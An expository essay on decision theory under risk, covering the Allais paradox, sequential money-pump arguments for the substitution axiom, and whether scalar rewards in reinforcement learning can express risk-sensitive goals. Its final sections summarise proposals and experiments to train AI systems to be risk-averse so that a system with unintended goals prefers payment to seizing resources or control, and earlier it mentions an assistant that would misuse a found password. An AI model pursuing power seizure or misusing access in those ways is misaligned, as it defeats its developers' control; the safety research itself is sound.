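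People who think probabilities only summarise preferences can regard all these versions as equivalent. Realists, who think beliefs exist independently of preferences and help cause them, have to say which features of the numbers describe the beliefs. Elliott favours a view on which Zynda's version and the multiplying version are different notations for the usual one. But he also describes a version that distorts the agent's probabilities and then adds a risk function that undoes the distortion. On this view, that version describes a different mind, even though it produces the same preferences.

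Utility can likewise be read as a mere summary of preferences or as a measure of strength of desire. If u is only a summary, there is nothing to dispute, because 2^u with its own rule summarises the same preferences. If strength of desire is real, 2^u might be what measures it. An agent who obeyed every axiom would then be maximising the geometric mean of her strength of desire, not its average. So even a perfect defence of the axioms would show only that her preferences should have a certain pattern, not that she should maximise the average strength of her satisfied desires. The substitution axiom is the part of that pattern most in need of defence, and the main argument for it concerns sequences of choices.

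### Allais's lotteries in stages

Suppose a first draw determines whether the ball is among balls 12–100 or balls 1–11. If it is among balls 12–100, the prize is settled. Otherwise the agent chooses between 100 for sure and L, the lottery with a 10/11 chance of 500 and a 1/11 chance of 0.

| | Balls 12–100 (probability 0.89) | Balls 1–11 (probability 0.11) |
|---|---|---|
| First tree | 100 | Choose 100 or L |
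| Second tree | 0 | Choose 100 or L |

In the first tree, planning to take the 100 amounts to choosing Allais's lottery A, and planning to take L amounts to choosing B. In the second tree, the same plans amount to choosing C and D. Someone with Allais's preferences therefore wants to take the 100 in the first tree and L in the second. But the choice she faces after the first draw is the same in both trees.

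Johanna Thoma's *Instrumental Rationality Without Separability* (2018) follows an agent called Frieda through a version of these trees that goes back to Machina. Frieda has Allais's preferences, and she prefers 100 for sure to L when the two are offered on their own. At the start of the second tree she plans to take L. If she gets to choose, she takes the 100 instead, so she ends up with C although she preferred D.

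This can cost her money. Suppose that before the first draw someone offers, for a small fee, to bind her to taking L. Frieda can predict that she will otherwise take the 100, so she sees her options as C and D minus the fee. If the fee is small enough, she pays it. But she could have had D without the fee by turning down the offer and then taking L, so she is worse off by the amount of the fee whichever ball comes up.

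The agent with the squared risk function has the same trouble in the first tree. At the start she plans to take the 100, because A is worth 0.5 to her and B only 0.49505. After the draw L is worth 0.83 to her and the 100 is still worth 0.5, so she takes L. She would pay a small fee to bind herself to the 100, and would then have 100 minus the fee for certain when she could have had 100 for certain. Anyone with Allais's preferences who isn't indifferent between 100 and L will abandon her plan in one of the two trees. (If she is indifferent, a small bonus on one option breaks the tie.)

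### Hammond's argument

In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond turned this kind of case into a general argument for expected utility. He called his view consequentialism because it evaluates behaviour in a decision tree only by its outcomes. *Prerationality as Avoiding Predictably Regrettable Consequences* (Hammond 2022) restates the argument. Hammond calls a consequence predictably regrettable if it results from a mistake that the agent could have foreseen. The term doesn't cover losing a sensible bet through bad luck, or the feeling of regret that Loomes and Sugden built into their theory.

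Hammond considers every finite decision tree, and every part of a tree that remains once the agent has reached some point in it. He requires that what she ends up choosing depend only on which lotteries are available from that point on. So if the available lotteries are the same, neither the order of draws and choices nor anything that happened before she reached that point may affect what she ends up choosing.

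The substitution axiom follows quickly. Suppose an agent reaches a choice between M and N with probability p, and otherwise gets K. When she reaches the choice, her options are M and N. From the start of the tree, they are pM + (1 − p)K and pN + (1 − p)K. The tree's only choice determines the result at both points. She may therefore choose M when the options are M and N if and only if she may bring about pM + (1 − p)K when the options are the two mixtures, which is the axiom in its two-way form.

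Hammond proves that an agent can meet his requirement in every finite tree if and only if her preferences are complete and transitive and satisfy the substitution axiom and a strict form of the sure-thing principle. Completeness needs little argument, since he defines preference by choice. Adding continuity gives him expected utility for known probabilities. He must assume that every branch of a draw has a positive probability, because otherwise the agent would have to be indifferent between everything.

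So Hammond can show that Frieda breaks his requirement, but he still has to show that she should care. Ending up with C is not enough by itself, because although she disapproved of it at the start, she approves of it by the time she chooses.

### Gustafsson's argument

Gustafsson (2020), in *The Sequential Dominance Argument for the Independence Axiom of Expected Utility Theory*, uses a tree in which we don't need to know how the agent ranks 100 and L. It starts with the toss of a fair coin. On heads, she chooses between B and A minus a small fee. On tails, she chooses between C and D minus a small fee. Since she prefers A to B and D to C, she pays a small enough fee either way. From the start, her two most relevant plans look like this:

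| Plan | Chance of 500 | Chance of 100 | Chance of 0 | Fee |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A on heads, D on tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Always |
| B on heads, C on tails | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | Never |

The chances are identical, so following her preferences after the toss leaves her with a lottery that is plainly worse than one she could have had. The argument has four premises:

- If the agent strictly prefers one lottery to another, she still prefers it after some small worsening of all its outcomes.
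- She prefers one lottery to another if we can pair off their outcomes so that each pair has the same probability and the first lottery always has the better outcome.
- At every point she can reach, she doesn't follow an available plan if she prefers another available plan.
- If certain preferences force an agent to violate a requirement of rationality in some possible situation, those preferences are irrational.

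Someone who defends Allais's choices can hardly object to the second premise. Gustafsson notes that Buchak accepts a stronger principle. The argument depends most on the third premise, because it applies both before and after the toss. Before the toss, it implies that the agent should not follow the plan of paying for A and D, but after the toss it implies that she should pay. The fourth premise then implies that her preferences are at fault for this conflict.

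In his book, Gustafsson adds an earlier offer, so that the agent pays at once. She starts with a lottery that gives her B on heads and C on tails. If she pays a small fee now, an exploiter will let her keep it. Otherwise, the exploiter will wait for the toss and then offer her A or D for a larger fee. She foresees that she would accept the later offer, so she pays now to keep the lottery she already had.

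These arguments count against both Allais's and Ellsberg's choices, but they don't establish the whole substitution axiom. Gustafsson shows this with a deliberately odd theory in which outcomes are good, neutral or cancelling. A lottery's value is the chance of a good outcome minus the chance of a cancelling one, or zero if the difference is negative. A good outcome is better than a neutral one, but if we mix each half and half with a cancelling outcome, both mixtures are worth zero. The argument above doesn't rule out this theory, yet no utility function fits it. To rule it out, Gustafsson also assumes completeness, transitivity and a stronger principle of dominance. In 2020 he doubted that an argument of this type could establish completeness. His later book offers such an argument, but it needs several further premises about how an agent should act when she can't rank her options.

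### Risks already borne, and plans already made

Teddy Seidenfeld replied that agents like Frieda never had the better option. Given how she will choose later, turning down the fee leads to C, so she has not passed up D. Gustafsson answers a similar objection to another money pump by saying that the argument is meant to show a fault in the agent's preferences, not in her first choice, which may be sensible. The better option is out of her reach only because of what she will prefer later.

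Machina denied that the later preferences have to change. On his view, as Thoma reports it, a risk that the agent has run but that didn't come true is "gone in the sense of having been consumed" but still relevant. When Frieda reaches the choice in the second tree, she has just run a 0.89 risk of getting nothing, and she counts that risk as part of the lottery when she compares L with the 100. So she takes L, as planned. In the first tree she ran no such risk, and she takes the 100. She keeps to both plans and has no reason to pay anyone to bind her to them.

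This rejects Hammond's demand that nothing before the choice should matter. It is consistent, and it suits someone who dislikes having been at risk. But it leaves open how far back to look. Frieda ran many risks before the first draw, and if they all still count, she can't decide between 100 and L without reviewing much of her life. If only the risks in the tree count, her choice depends on where we start the tree.

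Edward McClennen's agent doesn't need past risks to matter in this way. She is resolute, meaning she adopts the best plan at the start and carries it out, even though she would choose differently if she had made no plan. A resolute Frieda turns down the fee, waits for the draw and takes L. Gustafsson distinguishes six versions of this idea and thinks none of them answers the money-pump argument.

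On the simplest reading, an agent who sticks to a plan despite now preferring to deviate acts against her current preferences. Gustafsson calls this irrational, because her preferences are supposed to reflect everything she cares about, including any value she sees in keeping to plans. Alternatively, making the plan might change her preferences or make her unable to deviate. The plan then works like an extra option that wasn't in the original decision tree, and an exploiter could charge her for it. Gustafsson adds that if she has to change her preferences to avoid exploitation, this suggests something was wrong with the old ones.

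Frieda might instead want to be steadfast. If this is a desire about her other desires, Gustafsson says it belongs in her overall preferences anyway. If it is an ordinary desire to stick to the plan, he thinks it is irrational, because the reasons for the plan have lapsed by the time she could depart from it. The last version of steadfastness he considers is keeping to a plan unless she prefers to depart from it. That is harmless, but it doesn't help Frieda, because she does prefer to depart.

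The point about changed preferences seems less damaging to Allais than Gustafsson suggests. If Frieda's plan changes what she prefers after the draw, she takes the 100 in the first tree and L in the second, so each tree as a whole gives her the lottery Allais thought a prudent person should want. Her preference between 100 and L now depends on what came before, but she keeps her preferences between Allais's four lotteries.

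### Is a lottery ever an end?

Gustafsson and McClennen disagree about whether an agent must act on the preferences between lotteries she has at the time of choice. Thoma thinks we can't settle this until we know what the agent's ends are. Instrumental rationality means taking good means to one's ends, whatever those ends are. Thoma asks whether a preference for one lottery over another can be one of those ends, or is only a view about how to get good outcomes.

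If lotteries can be ends, we have to decide which ones. Frieda's ends at any time may concern the lotteries still open to her. Then she gets what she wants most when she takes the 100, and it is no criticism that she wanted something else before the draw. Or her ends may always concern the lotteries that were open at the start, as Machina's remark suggests. Then she ought to take L in the second tree, and she can't be criticised for going against her preference between the remaining options. Hammond needs both criticisms to hold, but Thoma finds no single account of Frieda's ends that supports both. If both sets of preferences are among her ends, she needs to compromise between them, as people do with other conflicting ends, but she doesn't have to change her preferences to remove the conflict. Gustafsson's third premise, which judges the agent by her preferences both before and after the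 toss, faces the same difficulty.

Counting lotteries as ends also threatens the rule against choosing an option that is worse in every state of the world. Suppose someone wants certainty so badly that she prefers a guaranteed sum to a gamble that would pay more whatever happened. If that desire is beyond criticism, we can't tell her that she should take the gamble. Almost everyone in this debate, Buchak included, wants to keep the rule.

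So Thoma supposes that only outcomes are ends. Paying the fee is then a real mistake for Frieda, since it leaves her with less money whichever ball comes up. But her preference for 100 over L is no longer an end. If she wants only money, that preference is a view about how much risk to take in pursuing it, and instrumental rationality seems to leave her a good deal of freedom there. Thoma compares the Cookie Monster, who wants only cookies and likes them all the same. It may give up 40 cookies for an even chance of 100, or it may refuse, and neither choice obviously serves its desire for cookies better. Frieda can therefore refuse to pay the fee and take L, against her preference at the time, without failing any of her ends. She can also refuse to pay and take the 100, which leaves her with C but not with a sure loss.

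The argument fails to show that the agent must adopt preferences that obey the substitution axiom, whichever way we count her ends. Thoma grants that adopting such preferences would be one good way to avoid sure losses.

The reply depends on the claim that an agent may act against her own preference when that preference isn't an end. Gustafsson thinks that by then her preference already reflects everything that matters to her. This is hard to accept for someone like the Cookie Monster, because only cookies are at stake in her preference and she can see that acting on it will leave her with fewer. But Frieda now has preferences that she must sometimes ignore, and it isn't clear what they are for. She also has to work out when to ignore them, which someone who obeys the axiom never has to do.

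### Outcomes that carry their past

So far the outcomes have been sums of money. The argument changes if Frieda's outcomes depend on context, because the outcomes available to her after the draw may no longer be the same in both trees.

Suppose the person who would hate to win nothing after refusing a sure gain has utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1 for 0, 100 and 500, and −1 for "0 with regret". In a single choice she prefers A to B and D to C, as before. In the second tree, however, she is offered a sure 100 if she gets to choose, so taking L and losing would give her "0 with regret". At the start, planning to take L has an expected utility of 0.10 − 0.01 = 0.09, and planning to take the 100 has an expected utility of 0.11 × 0.85 = 0.0935. She therefore plans to take the 100, and she does so if she gets to choose.

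She would still pay a small fee to be bound to L, since D without regret is worth 0.10. But this isn't a sure loss, because she is paying to avoid having to refuse a sure gain. If ball 11 comes up, she has lost the fee but feels no regret. If she had turned down the arrangement and then taken L, she would have kept the fee but felt awful. Gustafsson's decision-tree argument fails against her too, because although his two plans have the same chances of each sum of money, only the plan with B includes a small chance of "0 with regret".

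Gustafsson accepts that the decision trees he uses may be impossible when outcomes include information about the rest of the tree. He answers with a principle of individuation close to Broome's, on which two outcomes count as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between them. He then argues that it is irrational to care, for its own sake, about sticking to a plan or about whether one has been exploited. By the time of the choice, the chance to have kept one's money is a sunk cost. His defence of the axioms therefore depends, as he acknowledges, on a claim about what people may reasonably want. The sunk-cost argument is also harder to apply to regret. The refused guarantee may be a sunk cost, but the regret is still to come, and someone who expects it has an ordinary reason to avoid it.

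The regretful person's escape also weakens the case for expected utility theory. If we include context in the outcomes, the sequential argument no longer constrains how her choices between plain sums of money should fit together. At most it supports the axiom for outcomes that include their context, and even that support is incomplete, because Hammond's proof requires that any outcome can come at the end of any decision tree. "Nothing, after turning down a sure 100" can't come at the end of a tree in which nobody offers a sure 100. His theorem therefore has the same gap as von Neumann and Morgenstern's, which needed lotteries that nobody could offer.

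Thoma points out that none of this helps someone who cares only about money. For such a person, the two choices after the draw really are the same, and any defence has to come from Machina's, McClennen's or Thoma's own arguments.

### Savage changes his mind

Savage defended the sure-thing principle without a money pump. *Savage's response to Allais as Broomean reasoning* (Dietrich, Staras and Sugden, 2020) quotes what he wrote in *The Foundations of Statistics*, two years after Allais tested him in Paris. He still felt drawn to his original answers, A and D, but he now preferred C to D. He had changed his mind by looking at the table of numbered tickets and setting aside tickets 12–100. On the other eleven, both choices depended only on whether he would give up 100 for L. He wouldn't, and he concluded that by reversing his second choice he had "corrected an error".

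Savage compared the error to one that a man might make when buying a car. The car costs $2,134.56, or $2,228.41 with a radio, and the difference seems trifling next to such sums. But the man then realizes that if he already owned the car, he would never spend $93.85 on a radio. The comparison is helpful, but it assumes that the two cases are alike. The radio does the same thing whether or not the man already owns the car, whereas setting aside tickets 12–100 hides a difference that Allais thought important, which is that A guarantees a prize and C will probably pay nothing.

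Dietrich and colleagues consider whether Savage's reasoning faces a problem raised by Broome (2013). Many writers assume that people who believe rationality requires something of them can reason their way to doing it. Broome doubts this, because it is hard to see how reasoning from a belief about what rationality requires could change one's preferences. Dietrich and colleagues argue that Savage avoids the difficulty because none of his premises is about what rationality requires. His account is therefore an example of how someone can come to satisfy an axiom by thinking about the choices themselves.

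The fact that people can reason as Savage did doesn't show that everybody should. He was persuaded by ignoring the tickets on which his choice makes no difference, which is an application of the sure-thing principle itself. A person who thinks that those tickets affect the value of the rest has no reason to ignore them. The economist Itzhak Gilboa has proposed calling behaviour rational for someone if she doesn't want to change it after seeing an analysis of it. By that test, Savage's first answers were irrational for him, but the 17 of Slovic and Tversky's 29 subjects who chose Allais's way after reading arguments on both sides may have been rational.

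Dietrich and colleagues also deny that Savage's example allows economists to correct other people's errors. A violation of an axiom doesn't show which choice is the mistake. Savage kept A and gave up D because he preferred 100 to L. Someone who preferred L would have kept D and given up A, which satisfies the axiom just as well.

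## Which goals under risk can a scalar reward express?

Reinforcement learning trains an artificial agent by trial and error. At each step the agent receives an observation, takes an action and is given a number called a reward. Training adjusts the agent's behaviour to increase the expected sum of its rewards. A designer therefore has to express a goal in numbers, much as von Neumann and Morgenstern expressed preferences as utilities. In his reward hypothesis of 2004, the computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed that we can think of every goal or purpose as maximising the expected sum of a single numerical signal.

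Whether a scalar reward can express every goal depends on what a goal is. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2023) treats a goal as a preference relation over lotteries whose outcomes are histories. A history is the sequence of the agent's observations and actions up to some point. A policy specifies how the agent acts after each history, so in a given environment every policy produces a lottery over histories of each length. One policy is at least as good as another if its lottery is at least as good at every length from some length onwards.

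### From utilities to rewards

If the preferences satisfy the four von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms, there is a utility function on histories. We can then define the reward for a step as the utility of the history after the step minus the utility of the history before it. If a robot's history has a utility of 0.2 before it opens a door and 0.5 afterwards, opening the door earns a reward of 0.3. The rewards add up to the utility of the whole history minus that of the empty one, because the intermediate utilities cancel.

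Every goal that obeys the four axioms has a scalar reward. But the reward for opening the door may depend on everything the robot did beforehand, and computing it may require remembering the entire past. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) point out in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* that most algorithms require a Markov reward, which depends only on the most recent step.

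Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, temporal γ-indifference, to guarantee one. Write tA for the lottery that starts with the step t and continues with A. For each step t there must be a number γ, between 0 and 1, such that the agent is always indifferent between these two mixtures:

- tA with probability 1/(1 + γ), and B otherwise
- tB with probability 1/(1 + γ), and A otherwise

The axiom is easiest to understand when γ is 1. Let t be an hour in a traffic jam, A an excellent concert and B a dull one. In the first gamble, a coin toss decides whether the agent sits in the jam and then hears the excellent concert, or hears the dull concert straight away. In the second, a coin toss decides whether the agent sits in the jam and then hears the dull concert, or hears the excellent concert straight away. Both gambles give the agent the same chance of sitting in the jam and the same chance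 of hearing each concert. They differ only in which concert the jam might delay, and the axiom requires the agent to be indifferent between them.

With a smaller γ, the agent cares less about what comes after the jam. Suppose γ is 0.5, the jam has a reward of −1, and the concerts have utilities of 10 and 4. The jam followed by the first concert is worth −1 + 0.5 × 10 = 4, and the jam followed by the second is worth −1 + 0.5 × 4 = 1. Both mixtures are worth 4, since 2/3 × 4 + 1/3 × 4 and 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 10 both equal 4. The jam halves the difference between the concerts from 6 to 3, and the axiom requires it to shrink every other difference by the same factor.

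The theorem is that preferences over lotteries on histories satisfy all five axioms if and only if there are a Markov reward r and a discount γ, both depending only on the step, such that

u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t)u(h),

and the expectation of u represents the preferences. The empty history has a utility of 0, so the rewards are unique up to multiplication by a positive number. The preferences also settle whether the agent discounts the future, and by how much.

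The person who would hate to win nothing after refusing a sure gain breaks the fifth axiom. For her, 0, 100 and 500 normally have utilities of 0, 0.85 and 1, but after a refusal, t, the utility of 0 falls to −1. The gap between 500 and 100 stays at 0.15, which requires γ(t) to be 1, but the gap between 500 and 0 doubles, which requires γ(t) to be 2. Her preferences satisfy the other four axioms, and a reward that depends on the history can represent them. A Markov reward can too, if the designer makes the final observation show whether she refused a sure gain.

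### What a history leaves out

If the agent's observations list the options, its history records what was on offer. A reward can then express the good manners of Sen's guest by favouring the second-largest slice on the plate. It can express regret over a refused guarantee just as easily, because the history includes both the offer and the refusal. Regret over refusing a gamble that would have won is harder to express, because the agent must also find out how the gamble came out. In Allais's table of balls, the agent can tell from the number on the ball. Otherwise the designer has to know the result and build it into the reward. Bowling and colleagues' framework allows this because the preferences may belong to a designer who observes more than the agent does.

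How disappointing it is to win nothing depends on the odds of winning. If a screen displays the odds before each choice, they are part of the agent's history, and a reward can distinguish winning nothing in B from winning nothing in D. Without the screen, an agent that takes a gamble and wins nothing has the same history whether the odds were good or bad, so any reward based on its history must be the same in both cases.

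Diamond's kidney problem arises again when the odds come from the agent's own policy. A hospital might want its software to choose at random between Ann and Bob. When the software gives Ann the kidney, the history is the same whether its policy was to choose her always or half the time, so no reward can make the random policy better than both fixed ones. The hospital can solve this by having the software request a coin toss and observe the result, because the history then includes the toss.

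Bowling and colleagues define preferences between policies so that two policies producing the same lottery over histories rank equally. For example, two assistants might differ only in that one would misuse a password if it came across one, and the other would not. If neither ever comes across a password, no reward based on what actually happens can favour the one that would not misuse it. Bowling and colleagues exclude such preferences from their definition of a goal, but a designer may reasonably care how an agent would have behaved. To train for that, she has to show the agent some passwords, which changes the environment.

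### A limit on the chance of ruin

People often state goals about risk as limits, such as "keep the chance of ruin at or below 5 per cent, then maximise the mean". If ruin is a loss of 100, this rule ranks 0 for sure above a gamble with a 0.94 chance of gaining 10 and a 0.06 chance of losing 100. The gamble has a higher mean, 3.4, but its chance of ruin is over the limit.

Mixing each option equally with 0 for sure leaves the sure option unchanged, but the gamble becomes a 0.47 chance of gaining 10, a 0.03 chance of losing 100 and a 0.50 chance of 0. Its chance of ruin is only 3 per cent and its mean is 1.7, so it is now the better option. This reversal of preference violates the substitution axiom.

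No utilities can fit both choices. The original choice requires u(0) > 0.94u(10) + 0.06u(−100). The choice between the mixtures requires 0.50u(0) + 0.47u(10) + 0.03u(−100) > u(0). Subtracting 0.50u(0) from each side and doubling the result gives the opposite of the first inequality. The contradiction arises for utilities on whole histories as well as for Markov rewards, so letting the reward depend on more of the history doesn't help.

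The rule also violates continuity. It ranks a sure gain of 10 above 0, and 0 above a sure loss of 100, so continuity requires some mixture of the gain and the loss to be exactly as good as 0. If the chance of the loss is at most 5 per cent, the mean is at least 4.5 and the mixture is better than 0. If the chance is any higher, the mixture breaks the limit and is worse than 0.

The rule limits the total chance of ruin, so the usual redescription can't capture it. That redescription includes the odds in the histories, so that losing 100 after accepting a 6 per cent risk is a special outcome. Suppose a coin toss sends the agent to one of two rooms, each of which offers the gamble. Gambling in only one room gives a 3 per cent chance of ruin overall, and gambling in both gives 6 per cent. Whether the agent may gamble in the left room therefore depends on what it would have done in the right one,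 which the history of a visit to the left room doesn't include.

### When a penalty works

Designers often subtract a penalty from the reward whenever ruin occurs, which can produce the right behaviour in a particular environment. The table shows what an agent does if it must commit to one option, depending on whether it follows the rule or maximises a reward with an extra penalty of 50 or 60 for ruin.

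| Environment | The 5 per cent rule | Penalty of 50 | Penalty of 60 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 or the gamble | Take 0 | Gamble (+0.4) | Take 0 (gamble: −0.2) |
| The same choice, but it arises only half the time | Gamble | Gamble (+0.2) | Take 0 (gamble: −0.1) |
| 0, or a 0.9 chance of +30 and a 0.1 chance of −100 | Take 0 | Gamble (+12) | Gamble (+11) |

A penalty of 60 leads to the right choice in the top row, but it makes the agent too cautious in the middle row and too reckless in the bottom row, where only a penalty above 170 would stop the agent from gambling. No penalty gets the top two rows right, because halving the chance that the choice arises halves the expected reward without changing its sign. A penalty gives a little extra risk the same weight in every situation, but under the rule that weight depends on how much of the limit the agent has already used.

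If the agent may randomise, the rule's best policy in the top row is to gamble five times out of six, which gives exactly a 5 per cent chance of ruin and a mean of about 2.8. A reward can make this policy optimal only at a penalty of about 56.7, where gambling and taking 0 are equally good, so gambling every time is also optimal.

Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman (2025), in *Beyond Scalar Rewards*, grant that a simple scalar reward may be enough for a specific task in a known and fixed environment. This claim is weaker than the reward hypothesis because it requires only that the reward rank the best policy first, not that it rank the others correctly. Subramani and colleagues explain that the full ranking matters because training often fails to find the best policy, and a reward that ranks the others incorrectly may then lead the agent to a bad one.

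### What the alternatives give up

Concave utility is the mildest remedy, and it gives up none of the four axioms. Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024), in *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, say that the substitution axiom excludes risk-sensitive objectives because of the Allais paradox. That is too broad, because it excludes only those that no utility function can represent. (They also call it "independence of irrelevant alternatives", which more often names a condition on menus.)

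The fifth axiom restricts the shape of the utility function, however. With u equal to the square root of total wealth, an agent with nothing prefers 40 for sure to an even chance of 100 or 0, but prefers the gamble once it has 1,000. An earlier gain has reversed a later preference, which no discount can do. With constant absolute risk aversion, or CARA, this can't happen. The utility function is u(w) = 1 − e^(−αw), where α measures the aversion to risk, and a gain of g followed by a further w is worth

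(1 − e^(−αg)) + e^(−αg)u(w).

This has the form r + γu that the theorem requires. If g is a loss, γ is above 1. Bowling and colleagues show that if γ is allowed to exceed 1, the fifth axiom becomes the condition that earlier steps never change later preferences. For other concave functions, the designer can add the agent's current wealth to its observations and make each reward the resulting change in utility.

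Adding this kind of information to the state works when the goal breaks only the fifth axiom, but Bowling and colleagues claim that it works more widely. In one of their examples, an agent receives 0 or 1 with equal probability and then chooses 0 or 1 itself. Its objective is the mean of the total minus three times the variance. Always choosing 1 scores 1.5 − 0.75 = 0.75, while choosing the opposite of what it received always gives a total of 1 and so scores 1. The agent must therefore remember what it received. Bowling and colleagues say that this objective violates the fifth axiom and that a richer state solves the problem.

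With that memory, a reward for ending on exactly 1 produces the right policy, but it doesn't express the objective. The objective ranks a sure total of 2 above a sure total of 1, so u(2) must be larger than u(1). It also ranks a sure total of 1 above an even chance of 1 or 2, so u(1) must be larger than u(2), which is impossible. The variance penalty violates the substitution axiom too, and more memory doesn't change that.

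A designer who wants the 5 per cent rule itself can train the agent under a constraint, which gives up both substitution and continuity. The best policy may then have to randomise, as it did with the gamble, and it may depend on where the agent starts. Shakerinava and colleagues prefer lexicographic rewards, which give up only continuity. Each history has a list of utilities in order of priority, and a lower-priority utility matters only when all the higher-priority ones tie. In their main case, the top priority is to avoid an outcome so bad that any lottery with a chance of it is worse than every lottery without one. In that case, if the agent discounts the future, there is always an optimal policy that never randomises and doesn't depend on where the agent starts.

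Lexicographic rewards don't express the 5 per cent rule either, because the agent keeps trying to reduce the risk of ruin even when it is below 5 per cent. It would give up any gain to lower a 3 per cent chance of ruin to 2.999 per cent. It wouldn't cross a road for a 10-dollar note unless crossing was at least as safe as staying put. Shakerinava and colleagues acknowledge that such rewards suit only objectives that nobody would trade off, which may be uncommon.

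One can also keep several rewards without ranking them. Bowling and colleagues imagine a driverless taxi that has to balance safety, punctuality and energy use. If one route is safer but slower than another, and nobody has said how much delay a given gain in safety is worth, neither route is better, though the taxi still has to take one. Leaving the rewards unranked gives up completeness, which Abel and colleagues think may be right for values such as happiness and justice that some philosophers consider incomparable.

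The remaining remedy is to judge a policy by its whole distribution of returns, where a return is the total reward from one run. A common measure is conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average over the worst runs, such as the worst tenth. CVaR violates the substitution axiom. The worst tenth of the original gamble averages −56, so CVaR ranks 0 for sure above the gamble. If each option comes up only a tenth of the time and ruin is certain otherwise, the worst tenth is all ruin in both cases, so CVaR ranks them equally, even though it ranks 0 above the gamble in the only cases where the choice makes a difference.

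*RA-RLHF*, a 2024 method, applies CVaR to language models, so that training concentrates on the responses with the lowest rewards. *Risk-Conditioned Fine-Tuning of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that this sets how cautious the model is during training, once and for all, and proposes a single model that lets users adjust the degree of caution when they run it. Such a model has a different objective at each setting, and the objective at any one setting can still violate the substitution axiom.

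| Remedy | What it gives up | Does it express the 5 per cent rule? |
|---|---|---|
| Concave utility | None of the four axioms; the fifth unless risk aversion is constant | No |
| Richer state | None of the four axioms; it restores the fifth | No |
| Constraint | Substitution and continuity | Yes |
| Lexicographic reward | Continuity | No, it keeps reducing the chance of ruin |
| Several rewards without an order | Completeness | Only if someone adds the rule |
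| Objective on the distribution of returns | Substitution, and continuity if it has a threshold | Yes |

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 ways of stating objectives and concluded that none is both more expressive than the rest and straightforward to optimise with current techniques. For example, temporal logic and long-run average reward can each express some goals that the other cannot. "Eventually reach the exit, and never enter the red area" is a goal that temporal logic can express but long-run average reward cannot.

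### Is one number enough?

David Silver, Sutton and two colleagues argued in 2021 that reward is enough, meaning that we can understand intelligence and all its abilities as serving the maximisation of reward. Bowling and colleagues distinguish this claim from the reward hypothesis. An agent might acquire every ability we associate with intelligence by maximising a reward, even if rewards cannot express every goal. According to Shakerinava and colleagues, Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in 2022 that scalar rewards can encourage unsafe behaviour where safety is critical. The 5 per cent rule supports Vamplew's side on what rewards can express, but it has no bearing on which abilities an agent could learn.

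Bowling and colleagues also answer the objection that people's choices often violate expected utility. They reply that a person's goals are different from her behaviour in pursuing them, and that their theorem concerns only goals that someone can express rationally. This reply works if Allais's chooser has made a mistake. But if she has thought about it and still wants A and D, her preferences between the lotteries may be part of her goal, and the theorem then implies that no reward that depends only on sums of money expresses it.

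A defender of scalar reward can argue that goals such as the 5 per cent rule are defective. In the environment where the choice arises half the time, the agent initially plans to gamble, because the total chance of ruin is 3 per cent. If it applies the rule again once the choice arises, the chance is 6 per cent, so it refuses. Like Frieda, it would pay a small fee beforehand to bind itself to its plan. This is a problem for an agent that keeps recalculating. It matters less for one whose designers optimise a whole policy in advance and then leave it unchanged, because that agent carries out the plan, as McClennen's resolute chooser would.

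Caution can also arise without any special objective. *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints* (2025) studies agents that must stop when their resources run out. Suppose an agent expects future income of 10 and can take a gamble with a 0.7 chance of an extra 3 and a 0.3 chance of bankruptcy. On average, the gamble adds 2.1 but loses 3 in future income, so even an agent that maximises expected reward refuses it. In other circumstances, the same threat makes agents seek risk. An agent's incentives may then differ from those of the person it works for, according to the paper. An owner who could replace a bankrupt agent for free would want it to take the gamble.

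### Training agents to be averse to risk

In Forethought's *Risk-Averse AIs* (2026), Elliott Thornley and William MacAskill propose training AI systems to be risk-averse in resources such as money and computing power, as a safeguard in case the systems acquire goals their developers didn't intend. They compare a system that only maximises expected resources with one that has CARA preferences. If each thinks it has an even chance of seizing everything, the maximiser will cooperate only in return for more than half of everything. CARA utility never exceeds 1, so the other system values an even chance of everything at no more than 0.5. With α at 0.01 per dollar, it values a 51 per cent chance of 394 dollars slightly more highly.

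The proposal works for a wide range of α. If α is 10,000 times smaller, the payment rises to about 3.9 million dollars, which they think developers could still afford for a very capable system. But if α is much larger, the system may prefer a near-certain theft of 10 dollars to waiting for a payment that may never come. The proposal also fails if the system is more confident of seizing control than of being paid.

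A scalar reward can express this kind of risk aversion. Thornley and MacAskill suggest paying a system during ordinary reinforcement learning according to the rewards it earns, with the payments set so that policies always rank the same by expected reward as by the expected utility of the payments. For instance, if the return R lies between 0 and 1, a payment of −100 × ln(1 − 0.9R) dollars has a CARA utility of 0.9R. A return of 0.5 pays about 60 dollars and a return of 1 pays about 230. So one policy can maximise expected reward and be risk-averse about money.

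They prefer constant absolute risk aversion (CARA) to Buchak's rule and to other concave functions partly because it is easy to reward correctly. Apart from risk-neutral agents, only CARA agents make the same choices whatever independent gains or losses they also face. Trainers therefore don't need to know what a system already owns or expects to receive. The same feature makes CARA compatible with a Markov reward.

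Nobody can safely train a system on real opportunities to seize power, so its caution has to carry over from small gambles. Zhang, Okoroafor and colleagues (2026), in *Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Risk Aversion in Language Models*, trained a small language model on low-stakes choices and then tested it on choices with astronomically high stakes. Before training, it chose the safe option, labelled "Cooperate", 2 per cent of the time. That share rose to about 70 per cent after training on worked answers, 52 per cent after training on pairs of better and worse answers, and 39 per cent when the researchers directly altered the model's internal activity. They conclude that caution can generalise across 98 orders of magnitude, but not yet consistently enough to rely on.

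In *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents*, Dhoot, Pandey and colleagues (2026) wrote a first-person description of a CARA agent and trained four models to behave as if they always had it in front of them. They then changed the format of the test, for example by asking for an action instead of an answer or by replacing probabilities with words such as "likely". With the best version of this training, two of the models made the CARA choice 90 and 95 per cent of the time on average, compared with 46 to 57 per cent after training on the benchmark's own questions. For the other two, training on the questions worked at least as well. All four models also became more inclined to prefer immediate rewards, which the description wasn't meant to teach.

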